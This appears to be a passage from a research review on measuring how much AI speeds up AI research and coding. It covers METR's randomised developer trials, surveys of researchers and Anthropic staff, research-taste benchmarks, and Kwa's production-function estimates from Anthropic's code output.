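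AI seems weaker at choosing among its own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave seven recent papers to six models, which proposed 415 small follow-up experiments in sets of five and ranked each set from most to least worth pursuing. Other AI agents then attempted all of the experiments, and AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. If the AI judges were right about which experiments were valuable, this supports the two participants who thought that checking ideas was harder than producing them.

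The split between ideas and execution also leaves out the step of choosing a concrete approach to a problem. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write research proposals using only literature published up to 2025, then compared the proposals with papers published in 2026. The models often found the problems that researchers went on to study, but rarely the concrete approaches those researchers took. The proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. The models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might do better.

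Matching human choices is an imperfect measure of judgment because people disagree about what to do next. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), ten people compared pairs of possible next steps for published projects and picked the one the project's authors had recommended only 61% of the time.

Agents also have trouble interpreting results. In the TasteVal runs, the strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. *RSI-Atlas* (2026), a pilot test of agents on steps from real research projects, found a similar problem. On projects where agents ran their own checks, the results contradicted the agent's explanation for 3 of 12 improvements. An agent that misunderstands why a change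 worked may choose the wrong experiment next.

Better data may reduce some of these weaknesses. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of past experiments to test whether models could predict which changes to a training method would work. Giving a model knowledge from those records could improve its rankings more than switching to a different model. Frontier companies run many experiments and keep the results, so they may be able to teach their models to check ideas sooner than outside tests suggest.

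The evidence so far supports the 15 participants' view of the order of automation, since agents learned to carry out experiments before they could direct projects. But research judgment consists of several skills, which are improving at different speeds. On problems with a clear score, AI may already design experiments better than human experts. It is still unreliable at ranking its own ideas, deciding which results to trust and recognising when a whole project has failed.

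How much this slows AI progress depends on the kind of work that progress requires. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. If so, progress could speed up greatly even if people still choose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a well-defined score. If it depends mostly on improving scores, companies seldom need the kind of open-ended research that the team's agents failed at.

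### What interviews can and cannot supply

Interviews help forecasters find mechanisms and variables they would otherwise leave out. The usual production functions for AI research have no separate term for how well researchers choose what to test, but two interview participants in 2025 were enough to show why one might be needed. Interviews can also suggest what to measure. One industry researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at evaluating ideas in fields they hadn't trained on. Tests of how well AI judges research ideas appeared the following year.

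Interviews are a poor source of rates and magnitudes. One company researcher expected AI to "add 5x" to their coding speed at an early stage of automation. For a more advanced stage, in which AI handles parts of the research by itself, the same person suggested "three to five times my speed". Both figures were ways of describing a large gain, and a forecaster who put them into a model would find no increase in researchers' speed between the two stages.

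Cunningham and colleagues include a "lack of taste" among the reasons human labour could remain a bottleneck, but they can't measure the size of the effect through interviews. They ask AI companies to publish direct measures instead, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces.

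## METR's randomised trials of AI coding tools

An interviewee's guess that AI will "add 5x" to coding speed is hard to use in a forecast. Randomised trials can provide a firmer number because they compare the hours people spend on tasks with and without AI. METR has run two such trials with open-source developers. In the first, AI slowed experienced developers down. The second probably missed much of AI's benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it.

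### How the first trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large, mature projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it contained more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial covered the tools of February to June 2025 and had five steps:

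1. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR asked them to split up any task that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording their screen. If the coin flip allowed AI, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
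5. Another developer usually reviewed the code. The first developer made any changes the reviewer wanted, then reported the time spent before and after the review.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise with AI even if people get no more done. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it.

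Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and METR's statistical model corrects for this.

### What developers and experts expected

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had done so by 20%. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier companies. Their predictions were even less accurate than the developers', though METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate one.

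| | Change in time with AI | Implied speed uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

Combining the two professions' forecasts would not have helped, because both erred in the same direction and by almost the same amount. The trial shows that the two professions can agree and still be wrong, though one trial can't show that either usually overestimates AI.

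The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, both with AI and without. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

The developers believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, or between 1.3 and 1.7 given the confidence interval. This figure comes from 16 people using one generation of tools, so later self-reports should not all be divided by 1.5. Knowing about the gap may make people more cautious in their estimates. In METR's 2026 survey, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work, and METR suggested that they did so because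 they knew about the gap.

### Why AI may have slowed these developers down

METR examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism about AI. They were free not to use it, so they could have stopped if they had known when it was slowing them down.

The developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of those projects also contributed to the slowdown. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. It seemed more useful for unfamiliar work. One developer, who was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Developers said that in large projects AI made stray changes that they had to find and remove.

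The AI tools also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay so that the software would keep working with older code, but the model lacked this information. The fifth cause was that the tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and starting again by hand.

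Critics often object that few programmers know their code as well as these developers did or have to meet such high standards. METR agrees, and says its results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. This difference limits how widely the result applies, but doesn't show that METR measured these developers incorrectly.

Another objection is that the developers had too little practice. Almost all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR's data give this explanation little support. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But with groups this small, METR could have missed a real difference, and some skills may take more than 50 hours to learn.

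The result is best treated as a measurement of early-2025 tools. METR already had preliminary evidence that agents working alone could often write the core of a solution, though they tended to leave out documentation and tests. The result could therefore change quickly if agents improve.

### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks.

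| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. A reanalysis of METR's public data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, put the overall speedup at 6%. The returning developers offer the best comparison over time, and the change from +19% to −18% suggests AI had become more useful to them. The comparison is imperfect because the +19% figure includes six developers who didn't return.

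If familiarity with a large project were the main reason for the original slowdown, the new developers might have gained more from AI tools than the returning ones. The new developers' estimated gain was smaller, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to tell whether the difference is real.

METR thinks the true gain was larger than these estimates, mainly because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the inconvenience.

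Some of this had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalled holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended tasks because these were harder to define in advance, even though AI might have helped more with them.

Agents also made it harder to count the hours spent on a task. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task, spends an hour on something else, then takes ten minutes to check the result. The developer could report ten minutes for the task or 70, and reporting 70 would hide most of AI's benefit. In its study of its own staff, METR found that the person with the largest time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 agents at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5.

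Participants sometimes abandoned tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one participant completed none of these tasks. If people give up on the slowest of these tasks, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

### How withheld tasks bias the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 1.8 hours, a saving of 10%, and the other three to half an hour, a saving of 75%. Together, the ten tasks take 20 hours without AI and 14.1 hours with it, so the true saving is about 30%.

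Now suppose the developer doesn't want to do the last three tasks by hand and leaves them out of the trial. The trial would then include only tasks on which AI saves 10%. Randomisation makes the tasks assigned to be done with AI comparable to those assigned to be done without it, but it can't provide information about tasks that were never included. Adding more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

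METR's figure of 30 to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks held back. If four out of ten such developers leave out the three tasks where AI helps most and the other six submit everything, the measured saving is about 23%. That is much closer to the true 30%, which is why METR thinks the bias is limited. But developers who refuse to take part remove all their tasks, and they may be those who have gained most from AI.

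This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. They may not be able to, since participants in the first trial were wrong about whether AI helped them at all. But the difference between two hours and 20 hours is probably easier to notice than the difference between 60 minutes and 71, so METR's view that the estimates are too low is reasonable, though the trial can't show by how much.

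### Other ways to measure the gain

METR listed six ways to continue the research: shorter and more intensive experiments, trials that randomise developers rather than tasks, trials in which METR sets the task, observational data, tests of AI agents on their own, and questionnaires.

Shorter experiments with higher pay could persuade more people to work without AI for a few days, but they would leave less time for the long projects on which agents may help most. Assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the random assignment. But fewer people would agree to give up AI completely. The results would also be less precise, because with 57 developers METR would be comparing two groups of fewer than 30 people whose speeds vary greatly, instead of more than 800 tasks.

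When researchers assign the tasks, participants can't withhold any. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* for work closer to AI research. Five people tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers by running the papers' code. They made 25 attempts by hand and 25 with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in random order.

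The attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long as those with AI. This probably understates the gain, because five attempts without AI hit the three-hour limit and none with AI did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The agents helped most often with installing software and getting code to run.

The participants also wrote the paper, and nobody independently checked whether the reproduced results were correct. They worked with unfamiliar code and much newer tools than METR's first participants had used, so the study can't show which of these differences mattered more. Reproducing a result also doesn't involve choosing what to study, which is harder for agents.

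METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, compared two AI models, so no one had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

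That figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. If another trial found that people using Opus 4.6 did the same task 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, then people using Fable 5 would be about 2.7 times as fast as people without AI. Researchers could link comparisons of successive models in this way and would need only one comparison with unaided work. The calculation works only if every trial uses the same task, because a model may help much more with one task than another.

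Making a script faster also suits AI, because the task has a clear score, and AI did well on tasks with clear scores in TasteVal. Participants in the two fixed-task studies couldn't change what they worked on, so both studies measure speed uplift on particular tasks, not value uplift.

Observational studies cover ordinary work and don't require anyone to stop using AI. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long it would have taken to write code for OpenAI's Codex software by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the core contributors' working days produced code that would have taken one engineer at least 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Without a comparison group, Epoch can't say how much of the increase AI caused.

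Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, had a basis for comparison because the 718 firms in their data adopted AI tools at different times. They found that AI coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but not all of the gain reached the firms' final output. With agents, code review took longer and more changes needed revision. A trial that times individual tasks could miss this delay if it doesn't count the hours of colleagues who review the code.

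Tests of agents working alone are easier than randomised trials to repeat with each new model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. But test scores don't show how much time a person saves. An agent may fail to finish a task after doing most of the work, or finish it but save little time because someone has to check every line.

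Questionnaires can cover a person's whole job, including work that no trial has tested, but they rely on people's own estimates of their speed, which can be wrong. The most useful design would therefore also measure the same people's speed on some tasks, to show how far off each person's estimates are.

### From open-source developers to frontier researchers

The 19% slowdown is very weak evidence about the effect of AI tools at frontier companies in late 2026. METR tested tools that are now far out of date, on projects chosen partly for their size and maturity. Researchers at these companies often write code for a single experiment, which doesn't have to meet the standards of a widely used software library. They may also have better models than the public and larger budgets for running them. These differences suggest that they gain more from AI tools than METR's volunteers did in early 2025.

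Other factors suggest that AI would speed up researchers' work less than METR's trials imply. METR's tasks were short and left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Researchers also choose directions, interpret results and wait for experiments. If half of a researcher's hours went on coding and AI cut that time by 18%, as it did for METR's returning developers, the researcher would work only 1.1 times as fast overall. Frontier researchers also know their own code well and rely on unwritten knowledge, two of the reasons METR gave for the original slowdown.

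The later trials make it likely that AI now speeds up some research engineering considerably, but they don't measure how much it speeds up researchers' work overall. Reproducing papers and speeding up one script are small parts of the job, and neither trial measured researchers' progress on their own projects. The gap between perceived and measured speed is more relevant to frontier companies, since their employees also have to guess how long their work would take without AI. But none of these trials shows whether those employees' guesses are as far off as the participants' were.

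Studying the companies directly has been difficult even with their cooperation. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A company could get clearer evidence by giving a random half of its research teams early access to its next model while the others kept the current one. No team would have to work without AI, but teams that share code would also share some of the benefit, so the trial would underestimate the new model's effect.

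## Surveys asking researchers how much AI helps them

Surveys cover more of a researcher's job than trials do, but the same people can give very different answers depending on whether they are asked how much faster AI makes them or how much more valuable it makes their work.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had been programming for 12 years but had used AI coding agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

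METR found participants through the code-sharing site GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each, but only about 2% of the people it invited by email took part. Those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. The response rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts, who are not very typical either.

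The survey had one question about speed and three about value, meaning whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

| Question | What respondents estimated | Answer equivalent to 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How much longer their tasks would have taken without AI | Twice as long |
| Value, in months | Time they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work" to last month's | 2 months |
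| Value, in people | How many "copies of you", without access to AI, their team would need to hire to replace them | 2 copies |
| Value, as a fraction | Share of the value of their work that they would have produced without AI | One half |

The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for the three value questions. METR also asked one of the value questions about a year earlier and a year later. The medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents therefore thought their value uplift had grown by about half in the past year and expected it to grow by a quarter in the next.

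### Why speed and value give different answers

Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, which AI doesn't speed up. She spends the other four using AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, everything she did that week would have taken 156 hours, so she could truthfully report a speed uplift of 3.9x.

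But without AI, she would never have spent three weeks building a dashboard. She would have put those four hours into her usual work. If the dashboard is worth as much to her project as four more hours of that work, AI has added nothing to the value of her week. If it is worth twice as much, AI has added 10%.

METR gives a similar example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website. It expected many respondents to be in this position, and was surprised that the gap between the speed and value answers wasn't wider. METR suspects that people often think about speed even when asked about value, which may partly explain the result. If so, the value answers are too high as well.

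Questions about time saved can also understate AI's benefit, because they leave out some of the gain when AI lets a researcher take on more valuable work than she could have done before.

### How far to trust the answers

METR designed the months question and the fraction question to produce matching answers. Someone who would have needed two months without AI should also say they would have produced half the value without it. But the two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR also expected higher answers to the question about copies, because several people sharing a job lose time coordinating, but those answers weren't clearly higher.

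Answers to the three value questions were moderately correlated, so respondents weren't choosing numbers at random. METR removed only 10 of the original 359 responses for problems such as saying in one answer that AI helped and in another that it hurt. Still, a forecaster could get either 1.4x or 2x from the same respondents, depending on which question the forecaster used.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. The median answer of 1.3x for March 2025 is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial expected from AI at that time, but in the trial they worked more slowly with AI.

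METR's own staff gave the lowest answers on value, and METR leans towards thinking this is because knowing about the earlier trial made them more accurate. They might instead have given the trial too much weight and underestimated their gains. Or they might gain less than other people because their work is different or they have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. These explanations have very different implications for everyone else's answers, and METR would need to time some of its staff's work to find out which is right.

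METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions:

- Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.
- Two described AI doing things that METR doubted current agents could do.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of the work more than its value.
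- Two gave too little detail to judge.

These seven had given some of the highest answers, so their cases are weak evidence about whether a typical answer of 2x is too high. But the cases suggest that forecasters should use medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect.

Finally, METR asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median was 29% of salary, which is roughly consistent with a belief that AI greatly increases the value of their work, but METR considers this weak evidence. Nobody had to give up any money. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some people offered more than their entire estimated salary. Employers also receive most of the benefit when their staff become more productive, so the amount employees would give up may be far below the value AI adds.

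### Anthropic's polls of its own staff

Most of METR's respondents worked outside the frontier companies. Anthropic, a frontier company, has polled its own staff and published some of the results in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests.

Anthropic's early questions were crude. Its 2025 *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time", and the highest option was more than 100%. An employee who thought AI had multiplied their output by ten had to choose the same answer as one who thought it had slightly more than doubled. The researcher with the dashboard could also have correctly said that she got more done.

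Later polls asked for a number:

| Model | People polled | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Median 2x, mean about 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 | Geometric mean about 4x |

The respondents in the Opus 4.5 poll were power users, as a post quoted by the LessWrong user wunan points out, so they probably gained more than most of their colleagues. In the Opus 4.6 poll, which Anthropic published in that model's *System Card* (2026), estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x. So few people responded that removing a single answer of 8x would lower the mean from about 2.5x to 2.2x.

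For the Mythos Preview poll, Anthropic asked technical staff to compare working with the model to working without AI. A geometric mean limits the influence of very high answers. The ordinary average of 2, 2 and 16 is 6.7, but their geometric mean is 4. The three polls covered different groups and used different methods to summarise the answers, so the rise from 2x to 4x is a poor measure of how much the models improved.

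Anthropic also asked 18 people about Mythos Preview's strengths and weaknesses. Only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months' work on the software around it. Respondents said it was weak at checking its own work, exercising research judgment and managing vague tasks that last a week. Evidently, people can feel several times more productive with a model even if they don't think it could replace an entry-level colleague.

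Anthropic has used staff surveys as evidence about risk as well as productivity. Its February 2026 risk report cited one in arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Reviewing the report, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field.

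### Four times the productivity, less than twice the progress

In the same document that reported the 4x figure, Anthropic estimated that AI had increased its overall pace of progress less than twofold, and the two figures can both be true.

The main reason Anthropic gives is that researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through researcher productivity would take an uplift of roughly 40x, about ten times what its staff reported. If the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers' output is constant, it must be about 0.19, because 40^0.19 is about 2. A genuine fourfold uplift would then multiply progress by only 4^0.19, or about 1.3.

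*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputes both the 4x figure and its conversion into faster AI progress. Redwood calculates that if all of a researcher's work went four times as fast, AI progress would go about 1.75 times as fast, and that a speedup of around 5x would be enough to double the pace of progress. But it thinks the speedup for Anthropic's staff was far below 4x, and its rough guess for Mythos Preview was 1.55x.

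Much of this disagreement could come from the word "productivity", which people can interpret as any of the kinds of uplift in METR's survey. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI. That is speed uplift on new tasks, which include the dashboards. Even if 4x is an accurate estimate of that speed uplift, researcher uplift could be much smaller. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tries to avoid self-reports by estimating researcher uplift from how much code Anthropic's staff produce.

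A model's effect on research also takes time to show up in measured progress. Staff who had just started using Mythos Preview were describing its effect on their current work, while the progress Anthropic could measure came from work done with earlier models. Anthropic therefore argued that the recent speedup in its progress was weak evidence about Mythos Preview's own effect. Redwood replied that if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

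Anthropic's claim that progress had not doubled has since become harder to defend. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

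METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November, drew on staff surveys, about 15 interviews and data on the company's models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. That would imply that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The estimate is uncertain because different ways of analysing the test scores give a total acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

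These newer figures estimate how fast the company's models are improving, so they can't confirm that individual employees were four times as productive in April. But they make it more likely that the employees' gains were substantial.

### When respondents answer a different question

A forecaster could try to avoid the conversion by asking researchers directly how much AI speeds up progress. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, asked a few current and former researchers at frontier companies, "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?"

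The question received five answers: one between 1.05 and 1.1, then 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. The group concluded from the respondents' other answers that at least two of them had not understood the difference between speeding up researchers' work and speeding up progress as a whole. The question's wording probably contributed to the confusion, since it uses "productivity" and "progress" in the same phrase.

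The confusion can matter more than the differences between respondents. Suppose someone answers "2" because AI has doubled their own output. With the elasticity implied by Anthropic's estimate, the right answer would be about 1.14. A forecaster who took the "2" literally would expect a year's progress in six months instead of ten and a half months.

The AI Futures Project suspected that even respondents who understood the question had underestimated the limits set by computing power. It published figures on its website of 1.05 for December 2024 and 1.13 for April 2025, which were lower than most of the answers. It based these figures mainly on its own judgment and used the survey as a rough check. That may have been reasonable, but it gave the survey little influence on the forecast. One critic worried that cutting a 20% speedup to 5% could hide a real signal.

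Surveys would be more useful if they asked respondents to estimate how much AI raises their own output with the same computing power, then how much faster the whole company is progressing, and to explain how they got from the first estimate to the second. The group said it would adjust the answers less if it could see that respondents understood the difference between the two.

### Better questions, and whether managers would know more

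METR mainly advises AI companies to define exactly what they want respondents to estimate, and to ask about value rather than speed. It also recommends larger samples, finer answer options, and a shorter survey than its own, which many participants complained was tiring. METR would like to repeat the survey with the same people so that it can compare what they expected for 2027 with what they report that year.

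METR also suggests attaching real consequences to the salary question. A company could ask employees how much money they would accept to give up their AI tools for a month, then take the tools away from some of them. Surveys could also ask employers how much their staff's access is worth, since employers receive most of the benefit.

Redwood would prefer an independent organisation to run the surveys and ask the same questions at every company. It would rather survey employees who understand the different kinds of uplift than a representative sample, because those employees would be less likely to confuse their own output with the company's progress. But people who have thought hard about AI forecasting often have firm views, and their answers may reflect those views more than what happens at work.

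METR proposes asking managers, or staff who study productivity, how much AI has raised the value of other people's work. Managers decide which projects to fund and how many people to hire, so they often have to judge what their staff's output is worth. For them, the question about "copies of you" becomes how many more people the team would need if it lost its AI tools, which is close to a decision they really make. Managers are also less likely to mistake easier work for faster work, because someone else is doing the work.

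But managers don't know how the team would have performed without AI either. They get much of their information from the employees whose estimates are in doubt, and managers who pushed for a large AI budget have a reason to believe it was well spent. Nor are people further from the work always more accurate. In METR's first trial, economists and machine-learning experts overestimated AI's benefit by more than the developers did, although unlike managers, they had never worked with those developers.

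In February 2026, the month of the Opus 4.6 poll, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20%, while the median employee in the poll reported a productivity gain of 100%. Both could have been roughly right, because they were estimating different things. With the elasticity of 0.19, doubling researchers' output would speed up progress by about 14%.

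Anthropic's experience after releasing Mythos Preview internally is better evidence for METR's proposal. Some employees said that the model had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than they had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up only positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had overlooked. But the investigations suggest that someone who traces a project from start to finish can correct an enthusiastic first impression. That is a reason to prefer the judgments of productivity researchers and closely involved managers to those of executives who see only summaries.

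METR asked the 48 founders and managers in its survey about their own work, so the survey can't show whether managers or staff estimate AI's effect more accurately. METR knows of only one study that collected both self-reports and trial results from the same people, its own first trial, and that study didn't collect managers' estimates. A company that gave some teams early access to a new model as a trial could also ask managers and staff to estimate the effect, then see whose estimates were closer to the measured result.

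## What Anthropic's code output implies about its researchers' productivity

A company's code records can be used to estimate researcher uplift without asking anyone how productive AI makes them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging eight times as much code into the company's shared codebase per day as they had a few years earlier. A month later, Kwa used this figure to argue that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the useful output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with this conclusion.

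### Eight times as much code

The figure compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2021 to 2024, when the amount of code merged per person hardly changed. Output began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. It reached 2.5 times the 2021 to 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Claude wrote a few percent of merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026.

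Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad their code.

### The simple estimate

Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. AI now lets her write eight times as much code but doesn't help with the rest. Kwa treats code and other work as the two inputs of a Cobb-Douglas production function. Write *s* for the share of time she spent coding before AI, and *M* for the factor by which her code output has grown. Her other output hasn't changed, so her uplift is

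U = M^s

With *s* = ½ and *M* = 8, this is the square root of 8, or 2.83. AI would be as useful to her as working 2.83 times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

Her uplift is far below 8 because extra code is worth less and less when the other work doesn't grow with it. It is still higher than the 1.78 from the formula for a fixed mix of tasks, because she now produces more code instead of only finishing the old amount sooner.

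The estimate assumes that AI helps only with code, so it is too low if AI also helps with her other work. If AI also raised her other output by a factor of 1.3, her uplift would be 3.22.

### Why the elasticity of substitution hardly matters

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, which is separate from the one between labour and computing power. Kwa therefore also uses the CES form, in which it need not be 1. Write *g* for coding uplift. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, then

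U = [s × g^(σ−1) + (1−s)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

*M* is known to be 8. For any σ, one can therefore find the coding uplift that would produce eight times as much code, and from that the researcher uplift. Two cases show what happens to someone who used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week:

- **σ = 0.5.** Extra code is worth little without more of the other work, so she cuts her coding to about 7 hours. To write eight times as much code in that time, she must be 23 times as fast at it. She spends the other 33 hours on planning and analysis, and her uplift is 2.75.
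- **σ = 2.** Code can stand in for much of the other work, so she codes for about 33 hours. She needs to be only 4.8 times as fast to write eight times as much. Her uplift is 2.91.

AI speeds up coding far more in the first case, but the extra code is worth far less, and the two differences almost cancel.

Knowing only her coding speed would be much less helpful. If a trial had found a coding uplift of 8, the same formulas would give a researcher uplift of 2.2 for σ = 0.5 and 4.5 for σ = 2. Code output is more informative because it also reflects how researchers have reallocated their time, and so how much they value more code.

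The close agreement is partly luck. The effect of σ nearly disappears when output has grown by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of the mathematical constant *e*), and 8 happens to be close to that. Kwa's formulas give these uplifts for other levels of output, again with half of the time spent coding before AI:

| Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
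| 2.5 (last quarter of 2025) | 1.72 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| 5.8 (first quarter of 2026) | 2.48 | 2.41 | 2.34 |
| 8 (second quarter of 2026) | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 30 (hypothetical) | 3.54 | 5.48 | 8.47 |

Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to rule out very low values of σ. At σ = 0.3, researchers would have to code 114 times as fast as before and spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. At σ = 0, every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, a researcher could only double her other work, so she would have no use for more than twice as much code.

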